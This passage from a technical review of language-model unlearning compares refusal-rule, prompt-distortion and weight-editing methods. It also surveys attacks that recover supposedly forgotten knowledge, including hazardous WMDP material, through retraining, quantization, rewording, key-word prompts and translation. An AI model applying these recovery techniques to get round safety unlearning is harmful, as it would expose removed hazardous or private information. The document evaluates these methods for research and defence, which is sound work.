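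Pan and Wang probably used MMLU as well as the forget set to choose the threshold for the distance check. When they used the check alone, it refused exactly 5.0 per cent of MMLU questions with most of the embedding models and cluster counts they tried. A threshold based only on the forget set is unlikely to produce the same figure so often.

Even a 3.3 per cent refusal rate on harmless questions can be a nuisance. If one query in a thousand concerns forgotten material, then out of 100,000 queries the system would correctly refuse about 96 and wrongly refuse about 3,300, so nearly all its refusals would be mistakes. The rate may be lower in practice, since everyday queries may be easier to distinguish from WMDP than MMLU's questions on biology and computing are.

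The distance check does more than the rule check to limit refusals of MMLU questions. Without it, Llama-3-8B refused 27.4 per cent of them, although it saw only the three nearest rules each time. This is further evidence against showing rules to the model with every query. Without the rule check, the system refused only 5.0 per cent of MMLU questions and caught more of the forbidden questions (99.3 per cent in chemistry, compared with 93.4 with both checks). The distance check also cut the time per MMLU question from 139 milliseconds, when every query went to the rule check, to 45 with both checks.

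On TOFU with Llama-3-8B, the system refused 97.5, 94.0 and 92.5 per cent of the questions about forgotten authors in the three tasks, and 7.5, 3.9 and 0.6 per cent of the questions in the matching retain sets. The last figure is the best measure of wrong refusals, because the system had already processed all three forget requests and TOFU's larger forget sets contain the smaller ones. The first two retain sets therefore included authors it was supposed to forget, who accounted for about 9 per cent of the questions in the first set.

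Pan and Wang also reworded the questions and machine-translated them into six languages. The table gives the percentage of questions refused on the task with 20 forgotten authors. The comparison classifier was trained on labelled English questions.

| Version of the questions | ICCU, forgotten | ICCU, retained | Classifier, forgotten | Classifier, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.5 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
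| Reworded | 94.0 | 1.4 | 92.0 | 0.2 |
| French | 93.8 | 1.8 | 49.2 | 0.1 |
| Russian | 94.5 | 4.9 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Chinese | 90.7 | 27.7 | 6.7 | 0.6 |

The classifier was better on the original questions but nearly useless in Russian and Chinese. ICCU uses a multilingual embedding model, which places a translated question near the original. In Chinese, however, it refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered. Pan and Wang attribute this to forgotten and retained questions being too close together in the embedding space. Translating the authors' names may also have made the authors harder to tell apart.

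In a test of a longer series of requests, 100 of the authors were split into 20 requests of five, which were added one after another. By the end the system held 400 rules, four for each author. It refused between 93 and 100 per cent of the questions in each request, and these rates changed by at most 2 percentage points as later rules were added. The prompt does not grow either, because the model reads at most three rules per query. By contrast, repeated weight subtraction adds to the damage each time.

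Wrong refusals increased from 2 per cent of the questions about the other 100 authors after the first request to 5 per cent after the last. This is expected, because each new centre brings more harmless queries within the threshold, and the threshold can rise but never fall unless someone withdraws a request. Twenty requests are too few to tell whether wrong refusals would level off or keep rising in a service that receives thousands.

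The system is also less robust to the number of clusters than Pan and Wang suggest. In one series of WMDP chemistry tests, it refused 92.6 per cent of the questions when the number of clusters was 8 per cent of the number of questions, but only 66.9 per cent when it was 9 per cent. The distance check alone caught 99.8 per cent in the second case, so the rules must have caused the drop. The slightly different grouping had led the model to write worse rules. Using too few clusters also causes errors. With five clusters for 20 TOFU authors, one version of the system refused only 61.8 per cent of the forgotten questions and wrongly refused 41.0 per cent of the retained ones, presumably because a rule covering several authors becomes vague.

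### Distorting the question instead of refusing it

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, propose distorting the question rather than refusing to answer it, because a standard refusal does not resemble a retrained model's guess. A trained classifier first checks whether a query concerns the forget set. If so, the system changes the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. In the main version, it adds random noise to the first number in each list. The model then answers the distorted question without receiving any extra text, so the method doesn't depend on the model's ability to follow instructions.

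The strength of the noise, σ, is a single number. Let d(σ) be the gap between the distorted model's score and the score expected of a model without the knowledge, which is 25 per cent on four-choice questions. Liu and colleagues try slightly stronger and slightly weaker noise and then adjust σ:

σ_next = σ − η [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ,

where μ is the size of the trial change and η is the step size. Suppose σ is 1.0 and μ is 0.1, and the model scores 40 per cent with noise of 0.9 and 30 per cent with noise of 1.1. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the fraction is −0.10/0.2 = −0.5. With η = 0.2, σ rises to 1.1.

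This procedure needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. But its user must be able to change the embeddings, so a company that rents a model through an ordinary API can't apply it.

For WMDP, Liu and colleagues tuned the noise on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions, then used the same setting on 100 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion weights. These are the accuracies of three of those models, in per cent, before and after adding the noise.

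| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | 64.2 → 24.7 | 48.3 → 26.5 | 43.1 → 24.4 | 58.9 → 58.9 |
| Mixtral, 141 billion | 77.3 → 26.7 | 56.6 → 23.9 | 52.6 → 24.1 | 73.9 → 73.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2, 236 billion | 76.5 → 23.2 | 57.4 → 27.0 | 48.9 → 23.8 | 74.7 → 74.7 |

When given a plain instruction instead, DeepSeek-V2 still scored 54.4 per cent in biology, and its MMLU score fell to 71.2. The distortion left the MMLU score unchanged because the classifier did not select those questions for distortion, so the result depends on the classifier's accuracy.

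Thaker and colleagues found a flaw in an early version of the classifier. The test prompts began with a line naming the subject, and the classifier had learned to use that line instead of the question. Liu and colleagues removed the line, generated 3,000 synthetic questions and trained a new classifier. The classifier still needed good training data. A version trained on only 100 questions each from biology and cybersecurity, and two from chemistry, missed about 27 per cent of the forbidden questions.

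On TOFU, the results depended on the type of distortion. Setting some of the numbers to zero gave Llama-2-7B a forget quality of 0.92, 0.87 and 0.99 on the three tasks, close to the ideal of 1. Random noise of a fixed strength gave 0.77, 0.04 and 0.008, falling below the usual passing threshold of 0.05 on the two larger tasks.

The method did less well in a later test. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tried it on Llama models with one to eight billion weights. It scored between 0.08 and 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more forgetting, and they conclude that the models remembered nearly as much as before. They were promoting a competing method, and the original results suggest that a poorly chosen distortion could explain some of the difference.

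Turani and colleagues' own method scored at least 0.53 on all the Llama models. It also starts by comparing a query's embedding with cluster centres. If the query is close enough, the system subtracts a direction typical of the forgotten material from the model's activations in an early layer, then restores their original length. The researchers also tested ten requests in a row on models of two sizes. Their method's overall score stayed the same to two decimals, while half of the 16 combinations of model size and weight-changing method ended at zero.

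*STaR* (2026) raises a further doubt about distorting the prompt. When a model reasons through many steps, information it was meant to forget may appear partway through, and changing the prompt does not control the later steps.

*GUARD* acts while the model writes. After a classifier flags a query, the system finds the most relevant answer in the forget set, extracts its key phrases, and blocks those words and others with similar meanings. If the stored answer is that someone's father is a civil engineer, the model has to name another profession. On the task of forgetting two TOFU authors, Llama-2-7B's answers had a word overlap of 0.39 with the true ones, close to the retrained model's 0.41, and forget quality was 0.16. The drawback is that the company has to keep the data it is supposed to delete, because the system uses it to determine which words to block.

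### Auditing and revoking rules

ICCU's rules are in plain English, so regulators and customers can read what a company's system withholds and point to the wording of any rule they find too broad. They can't read a task vector this way, because it consists of billions of numbers. But a distance check determines whether a query reaches ICCU's rules, and that check relies on cluster centres that nobody can read. An auditor would therefore have to test the system with real queries as well as read its rules.

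A company can also revoke a rule if a request turns out to be fraudulent or a publisher grants a licence. Deleting the rule and its centre restores the model's answers without any training. This works only because the information is still in the weights, as Pan and Wang acknowledge, so the method doesn't suit cases where the law requires removal.

The rules also describe what the system is supposed to forget. A rule that distinguishes Jaime Vasquez from other authors probably has to name him, so a complete set of rules would also be a list of the people who asked for deletion. Pan and Wang state that nobody can recover the original data from the rules and centres, but they don't test this. In one setting, they divided 40 TOFU questions into 40 clusters, so each centre was the embedding of a single question. Turani and colleagues warn that the vectors their method stores need protection because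 they come from the forget set.

### Detection and loss of knowledge

A refusal rate measures how often the system recognizes a subject, so it can be high even if the model has nothing to forget. Pan and Wang obtained the TOFU refusal rates above with ordinary versions of Llama, which had never trained on the invented authors and didn't know the answers. The system still refused up to 97.5 per cent of questions about the authors it was meant to forget.

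Their accuracy scores on WMDP have a similar limitation. When the model checks the rules and answers the question in a single call, it can choose a fifth option, E, to signal that a rule matches. The software then picks one of the four real options at random. Qwen3-14B's accuracy in biology fell from 79.6 to 28.9 per cent mainly because the software replaced its answers to 91 per cent of the questions with random letters.

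Turani and colleagues tested detection separately from forgetting by keeping their query detector but replacing the change in activations with an instruction to refuse. When a Llama model with one billion weights had to forget two TOFU authors, this replacement lowered the forgetting score from 0.68 to 0.13 and forget quality from 0.77 to 0.003. Word overlap with the true answers rose from 0.50 to 0.80. The small model apparently ignored the instruction much of the time, even when the system had correctly detected the subject. A fixed refusal from the software would have kept those answers from the user, but the model would still have assigned the true answers the same high probability.

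## Recovering knowledge by changing the weights

Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without its refusal rules or instructions, and it will answer from everything it learned. Recovering information is harder if the weights were edited to remove it, because they may no longer contain it.

### Reversing a subtraction

Anyone who has the task vector can undo a subtraction exactly by adding the vector back. A developer can prevent this by deleting the vector, the fine-tuned copy and the original weights.

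Deleting the original task vector doesn't stop someone who has the forget set from reversing the edit, because fine-tuning on that set again produces a similar vector. In the three-weight example, suppose the new vector is (0.18, 0.02, −0.27) instead of (0.20, 0, −0.30). Adding half of it to the edited weights gives (0.49, −1.19, 0.815), which is close to the original (0.50, −1.20, 0.80).

However, neither kind of reversal shows that the edited weights still held the information. The vector comes from training on the forget set, so it carries the information. Adding it would bring the knowledge back even if subtraction had returned the model to weights never trained on the data. Someone who has the whole forget set also gains little from a model that can recite it, so the greater worry is someone who has only part of the information and wants the rest.

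A stored update can also help the developer. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, K-FADE, withstood fine-tuning. But a provider that lets customers fine-tune a model through an API still controls the weights, and can reapply the stored K-FADE update afterwards. A provider could presumably subtract a stored task vector again too. The second subtraction would do more damage to other knowledge unless the customer's training had undone the first. The provider would also have to keep a file that can reverse the forgetting.

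### A test with facts that cannot be guessed

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has to forget that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the information is gone, the edited weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as they would have been if the right answer were 1949. Let Y be the answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then means

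I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this directly for a language model, so they estimate it with an experiment.

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another. Knowing that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, for example, is no help in guessing when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain.
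2. Make the model forget all of them.
3. Retrain the edited model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining can't teach the model the answers to the final test. If the model answers correctly, the edited weights must still have contained those answers, and the retraining only made the model give them.

Deeb and Roger ran their main tests on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, using three sets of facts from its pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones removed. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions. They used plain sentences for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method could not pass by disrupting only one format.

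The experiments covered three main methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. RMU scrambles the model's activations, and the third method trains the model on wrong answers. The experiments also included RepNoise, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning harder. They did not include task vectors.

The models unlearned with the three main methods had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on retained knowledge. Retraining brought their accuracy on the untaught facts back to at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25 per cent, retraining could still recover much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge of historical dates. Retraining also overcame RepNoise after a longer search for suitable settings.

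The 88 per cent figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing gives 25 per cent on a four-choice question. If the original model scores 70 per cent and the unlearned one 62 per cent, the recovery rate is 89 per cent, but the unlearned model has regained only 82 per cent of the accuracy above chance. This correction doesn't change the conclusion that most of the information was still in the model.

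A low score after retraining is weaker evidence than a high one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. To check whether the test could detect hidden information, Deeb and Roger deliberately built a model that hid it. They taught the model the birth years of invented people using only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birth years was 35 per cent after unlearning and 83 per cent after retraining on others, so the test can detect at least some hiding of individual facts.

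### Facts from pre-training and facts from fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger also tested facts that the model had learned in a later round of fine-tuning. They invented names, gave each a random year of birth and taught these to the model before making it forget them. The recovery rate was still high with RMU, but below 35 per cent with gradient difference and with training on wrong answers.

That is close to what we would expect if the birth years had been completely removed. A model that had never seen them scored up to 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, partly because the researchers reported the best result from several settings. If the original model knew the birth years almost perfectly, a model that had never seen them would have a recovery rate of about 31 per cent.

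The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. Their suspicion rests on a single dataset, and an earlier version gave the opposite result. In that version, some names accidentally appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer's question led the researchers to find and remove the duplicates, the recovery largely disappeared for two of the methods.

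If the finding holds more widely, it weakens much of the evidence on task vectors. Most experiments that use task vectors to remove facts rely on TOFU, MUSE or RESTOR. In all three, the material to be forgotten is added by fine-tuning after pre-training. TOFU uses invented authors, MUSE uses news and novels, and RESTOR uses misinformation. Even a task vector that passed every recovery test on TOFU might fail on a fact that appeared in thousands of pre-training documents.

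The way negation works also gives a reason to expect this difference. If the model saw the data late in training and the developer has a clean checkpoint from before then, the vector approximates the change that put the information into the weights. Subtracting it moves the weights back towards their earlier values, which leaves little for retraining to recover. A vector computed from the target model may leave most of the information in place. For facts scattered through pre-training, developers usually have no clean checkpoint that is recent enough.

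### Storing the weights at lower precision

Unlearned knowledge can be recovered without further training. People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to fewer possible values so that it fits on a smaller machine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can undo unlearning by accident.

With N bits per weight, the gap between neighbouring values is

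Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where max|w| is the size of the largest weight in a group. If that is 200, the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.56 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes 0, so an edit that moves a weight from 3 to 4 disappears. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 1 gives about 64 per cent of them a new rounded value at 8 bits, but only 4 per cent at 4 bits. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes taking the rounding into account during unlearning.

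Unlearning methods usually make only small changes to the weights to avoid damaging other knowledge, and rounding then gives most weights the values they would have had without unlearning. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and a gentler variant, negative preference optimization (NPO). As a safeguard, they combined each method with either training on the retain set or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it. The table shows verbatim memorization on the Books part of MUSE and knowledge memorization on News.

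| | Books, full precision | Books, 8-bit | Books, 4-bit | News, full precision | News, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 63.9 | 54.4 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 28.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 27.1 | 50.9 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 51.4 |
| NPO, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
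| Retrained model | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 | 33.1 | 36.0 |

On average, the methods with a safeguard left 21 per cent of the knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. GPTQ and AWQ, which round to 4 bits in more elaborate ways, gave much the same results on News as simple rounding.

Simple rounding uses no outside data, so it can't teach the model anything. Whatever the rounded model can recite must have been recoverable from the edited weights. Rounding hardly changed the retrained model's scores, which confirms this. Rounding also repaired some of the damage from unlearning. With gradient ascent and retain training, the score for knowledge of the retained news articles rose from 34.2 to 47.7. Rounding didn't recover the forgotten knowledge after gradient ascent without a safeguard, but only because that method had already ruined the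 model.

Cai and colleagues ran the same test on PerTA, their method of scaling each entry of a task vector separately. These results are averages over the three TOFU tasks for the gradient-based version of PerTA, on a model with one billion weights.

| | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Forget quality (log) | −0.69 | −1.34 |
| Extraction strength, forget set | 0.072 | 0.095 |
| Extraction strength, retain set | 0.376 | 0.421 |
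| Model utility | 0.556 | 0.560 |

Rounding brought back little of the forgotten text. Extraction strength on the forget set was 0.726 before unlearning, and rounding raised it by 0.023, about 3.5 per cent of what PerTA had removed. But average forget quality fell just below the usual threshold of −1.3, and the retain set also became easier to extract. Both changes are in the direction Zhang and colleagues would predict, though much smaller.

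Cai and colleagues conclude that PerTA still does better than other methods after rounding. However, their table gives the other methods' scores from before rounding, so it can't show whether PerTA withstands rounding better. The table also leaves out the plain task vector.

A task vector from a clean checkpoint may withstand rounding well because it is roughly as large as the change that taught the model the facts. Rounding that erased the subtraction would probably erase much of the original learning too. This reasoning doesn't apply to a very short vector from a target model that has already memorized the data, and it is less certain for PerTA, which shrinks many of the vector's entries.

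Larger edits are an obvious defence. Zhang and colleagues' method, SURE, raises the learning rate but updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. Combined with NPO and retain training, it reduced verbatim memorization of the novels at 4 bits from 66.0 to 0.0. Combined with gradient ascent and retain training, however, it reduced the model's score on a truthfulness test from 35.1 to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as very sensitive to its settings.

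Two newer methods held up better. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though general performance fell somewhat at 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that rounding to 4 bits raised knowledge memorization on News by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the retrained model's 33.1 in the table above. On Books, memorization fell by 5.4 points to 25.5. Neither method uses task vectors.

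### Relearning in later studies

Studies of relearning differ in what they teach the model before testing it, and some retrain it on the data it was supposed to forget. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models once on the entire forget set. In a model with six billion weights, accuracy on that set returned to about 77 per cent for two of the methods, compared with 78.9 per cent before unlearning. This is weak evidence that the information was still in the model, because the retraining supplied it again. One of the two methods had also lowered accuracy by only a few points.

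Xu and colleagues found that after many unlearning requests, a model could lose almost all its accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set, yet a short round of fine-tuning sometimes restored both. Quantization and changes to the prompt did not recover the knowledge in these cases. One method can therefore recover knowledge that another cannot, and poor general performance does not mean that the information is gone. They distinguish four outcomes, according to whether the forgetting can be reversed and whether it ruins the model. Permanent forgetting without wider damage, the desirable outcome, was extremely hard to achieve, though they found one case that looked like it.

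Other studies keep the retraining data separate from the test data, as Deeb and Roger do. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), models retrained on 10 or 30 per cent of the forget set regained much of the rest. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods first reduced accuracy to below 0.4 (guessing gives about 0.35). Retraining on similar but different data raised it above 0.45 after one pass and to about 0.5 after five. With the paper's own method, accuracy stayed below 0.4.

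*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) adds a control that many of these tests lack. It retrains each unlearned model on a random tenth of the forget set, then does the same with a model that was never trained on that set. If both improve equally, the improvement is new learning rather than recovered knowledge. The control model's extraction strength stayed low throughout, while models unlearned by ordinary methods regained more. The paper proposes updating each weight matrix as a whole instead of entry by entry. This lowered the final extraction strength for every method tested, and with NPO the result stayed close to the control.

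Retraining can recover forgotten knowledge even when the training data is unrelated to it. *Erase or Hide?* found that harmless further training restored the target knowledge in most of its models, and Doshi and Stickland also found that training on unrelated data restores performance. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) suggests why, using networks simple enough for researchers to identify what each neuron computes. In these networks, unlearning often left the weights close to their old values, so even a nearly random change from unrelated training could make the erased concept readable again.

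*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses task vectors to study how later fine-tuning affects unlearning, not to cause forgetting. It subtracts the original weights from the unlearned ones to get an "unlearning direction" and checks whether fine-tuning preserves it. After unlearning with NPO, fine-tuning largely undid this direction. The paper proposes adding a penalty during unlearning, based in one version on mathematics problems, which kept the direction more stable.

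### Why relearning is easy and how to make it harder

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed explanation in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They recorded a model's internal activations on the forget set and ranked the directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few directions accounted for most of the variation and were common to many examples. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change.

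In a simplified, linear version of the problem, they derive the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps reverses only 3 per cent.

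Their defence excludes the dominant directions when calculating the unlearning loss, so the edit has to rely on the minor ones. They then repeated Deeb and Roger's test on facts that Llama 3.1 had learned in pre-training. The table gives accuracy in per cent for RMU and for the defended method with the lowest accuracy after retraining.

| | Before unlearning | RMU | RMU, retrained | Defended | Defended, retrained |
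|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Years of events | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

RMU lost most of its effect, while the defended models stayed near the 25 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. The defended models also kept 63.8 to 64.7 per cent accuracy on MMLU, close to the original 65.1, whereas RMU lowered it to between 45.5 and 56.8. However, the defended method combines techniques, and much of the improvement comes from another of its parts, an earlier technique that filters the gradients. Sharpness-aware minimization, another proposed defence, looks for weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, but it helped only inconsistently.

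These are the most encouraging results on pre-trained facts, but they don't prove that the facts were removed. According to the formula, training for a hundred times as many steps could also undo the change along the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would still fail because the updates from different examples conflict along those directions and largely cancel out. They leave quantization for future work.

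### How far the results apply to task vectors

There is much less direct evidence about task vectors. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods, including task vectors, on three models with eight to 32 billion weights, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books. Subtracting task vectors removed 59 to 69 per cent of the models' accuracy on direct questions, so the models could still answer many of them before any attempt at recovery. The researchers then applied three recovery methods, including quantization, and concluded that knowledge remains highly vulnerable after unlearning. That conclusion covers all six methods together, so it is only limited evidence about subtraction.

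The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes whether task vectors are robust and whether they guarantee forgetting as open questions. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, conclude that none of the method families they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. Their review concentrates on gradient-based methods, so it doesn't settle whether subtracting a task vector could do this.

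The results for gradient ascent and its variants are probably the best guide to a vector computed from the target model, because such a vector also relies on gradients from a model that already knows the data. The results for RMU are a poorer guide because RMU disrupts activations and does not try to reverse what training did to the weights.

Xiao and colleagues' explanation may also apply to subtracting a task vector. The vector includes directions that many examples share, and later training could easily restore those directions. Methods that remove shared directions from the vector to protect other knowledge, such as the one by Damirchi and colleagues, might therefore also make the forgetting harder to reverse. This is a conjecture, since those methods compare task vectors with one another, whereas Xiao and colleagues analyse activations on the forget set.

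After Gao and colleagues applied plain subtraction to GPT-Neo, the model could complete few of the passages it had memorized in pre-training. A good follow-up would be to retrain the edited model on some of those passages and test it on the others, which would show whether subtraction had removed them or only stopped the model from reciting them.

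## Recovering knowledge by changing the prompt

People who can only query a model can reword a question, put examples before it, switch to another language or keep asking, but they can't retrain the model or round its weights. If one of these attempts produces an answer that the prompt didn't contain and that the model couldn't easily guess, the model still held the information. Most of the tests below used models with edited weights, so there is much less evidence about in-context instruction.

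### Rewording and worked examples

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied two methods that edit weights, RMU and LLMU, to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. They tested the models on general biology and on the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP.

They then changed the multiple-choice questions by replacing technical terms with common words, adding filler text, or translating the question. In another test, they put five answered questions from an unrelated subject, such as physics or law, before the real one. The table gives the results for Llama in per cent, using whichever prompt worked best in each case.

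| Method and subject | Accuracy, original model | Accuracy, unlearned | Accuracy, best prompt | Correct when it answered, unlearned | Correct when it answered, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, general biology | 69.6 | 11.7 | 39.6 | 57.2 | 64.3 |
| LLMU, WMDP biology | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 59.4 | 48.6 |
| LLMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 | 51.4 | 46.8 |
| RMU, general biology | 69.6 | 13.6 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 42.4 |
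| RMU, WMDP biology | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 29.6 | 30.4 |
| RMU, WMDP cybersecurity | 46.6 | 6.0 | 16.4 | 33.6 | 27.4 |

Doshi and Stickland report that simple changes to the prompt can raise accuracy more than tenfold. That happened in two of the twelve combinations of model, method and subject. Both used LLMU on Llama, and the gains came after translation into Hindi and Farsi. In the other ten, accuracy rose by at most 250 per cent, and in one of them no prompt helped.

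The low starting scores explain much of the rise. The unlearned models often gave no valid answer, which counted as wrong. Judging by the figures, the LLMU model gave a valid answer to about 2 per cent of the cybersecurity questions in English and 38 per cent in Farsi. Guessing at every question would have raised its accuracy from 1 to 25 per cent without any knowledge.

When the edited model did answer in Farsi, it was right 46.8 per cent of the time, about as often as the original model was overall, so it wasn't guessing. The edit had mostly stopped the model from answering, and the knowledge was still there. The RMU model's answers were much closer to chance, so the prompts recovered little knowledge from it.

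Further training recovered far more knowledge than any prompt did. After fine-tuning on ordinary web text, both unlearned Llama models scored about 47 per cent on the cybersecurity questions, slightly above the original model's score. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the two methods teach a model to filter out certain questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

Some rewordings ask for a fact indirectly. *OFMU* (2025) tested edited models on TOFU with paraphrases, translations and two- or three-step questions. NPO and its variant SimNPO did worse on the translated and multi-step questions. Cong and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the leadership author whose father is a civil engineer. Four models with edited weights answered Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whom they were supposed to have forgotten. A filter that searches questions for forgotten names would also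 have let this question through.

Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 questions, each asking about one forgotten author and one retained author. After unlearning with NPO, word overlap with the forgotten answers fell only from 0.37 to 0.31, while overlap with the retained answers fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The retrained model scored 0.28 on the forgotten answers and 0.25 on the retained ones. A rule that refuses whole queries would also have trouble with these questions, because it would withhold the half the user is entitled to.

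### Naming the key words

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, included task vectors among the six weight-editing methods they tested. They began by measuring how much each word of a question contributes to the model's answer:

contribution = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question without the word),

averaged over the tokens of the answer. If removing "Scotland" from a question lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.80 to 0.20, the word's contribution is log 4, or about 1.39.

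On the News part of MUSE, the model with a subtracted task vector relied on largely the same words as before for 72 per cent of the questions it still answered correctly, but for only 27 per cent of those it now got wrong. Zhang and colleagues infer that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. This reasoning is partly circular, since a different answer will naturally depend on different words.

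Their recovery test is more informative. They took the words in the question that had mattered most to the original model and added a short phrase telling the edited model to focus on some of them. The phrase revealed no part of the answer. For comparison, they also randomly sampled many answers to the unchanged question. The table shows the percentage of forgotten answers that each approach recovered.

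| | Task vector, random answers | Task vector, key words | Average of six methods, random answers | Average of six methods, key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 66.7 | 83.3 | 33.8 | 51.2 |
| Books | 33.3 | 50.0 | 15.3 | 30.7 |
| WMDP biology | 41.0 | 65.2 | 31.3 | 54.4 |

This is the most direct evidence on whether a new prompt can undo a subtraction, and it looks bad for the method. However, the task vector came from the target model, and when Lee and colleagues used that starting point on MUSE, subtraction changed almost nothing, so there may have been few forgotten answers to recover. The task vector's percentages for News and Books are all exact sixths, which also suggests that they were calculated from few answers. Nobody seems to have run this test on a vector from a clean checkpoint.

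Zhang and colleagues also tried several sets of key words for each question, and apparently counted a success if any of them worked. On a four-choice test like WMDP, at least one of three random guesses will be right 58 per cent of the time, so the WMDP figures are weak evidence without a retrained model for comparison. The News and Books answers are names, numbers and short phrases, which are much harder to guess. The key words came from the model before unlearning, so an outsider would find the test harder to repeat.

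### Other languages

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, studied UNLEARN, a close relative of task arithmetic. Instead of taking the difference between two models, UNLEARN trains a compact matrix T on the unwanted material for one layer at a time, with the other layers frozen. It then removes from T whatever related tasks also use. For a direction v in T and a direction u from a related task, the part to keep is

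v′ = v − (v·u / u·u) u.

If v is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), v′ is (0, 4), which is perpendicular to u. With T′ as the matrix rebuilt from these directions, the new weights are

W′ = W − αT′ − (1 − α)T.

An α of 1 subtracts only what is unique to the unwanted material, and an α of 0 subtracts everything.

Lizzo and Heck edited models using TOFU facts in one language and then asked about the same facts in other languages. These are the forget quality scores for Llama 3 on the task with 20 forgotten authors. Lizzo and Heck count any score above 0.1 as forgetting.

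| Language of the questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.257 | 0.0017 |
| Spanish | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, native script | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.174 | 0.090 |

The English edit carried over to Spanish, Italian and even Hindi in Latin letters, and only narrowly failed in Hindi script. The Hindi edit carried over poorly. A company that serves users in many languages therefore can't rely on testing only in the language it used for unlearning. The English edit also reduced model utility more in Hindi (from 0.41 to 0.28) than in English (from 0.62 to 0.60).

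Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles a retrained one, so a low score could mean either that someone can get the facts by asking in Hindi or that the model has become abnormally bad at those questions. Lizzo and Heck attribute the pattern to a component of the weights that all the languages share and a smaller component for each language. Removing the shared component caused forgetting in every language, while removing a language's own component mainly affected that language.

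Translation is one of the few tests that researchers have also run on a prompt method. ICCU's refusal rules still caught translated questions.

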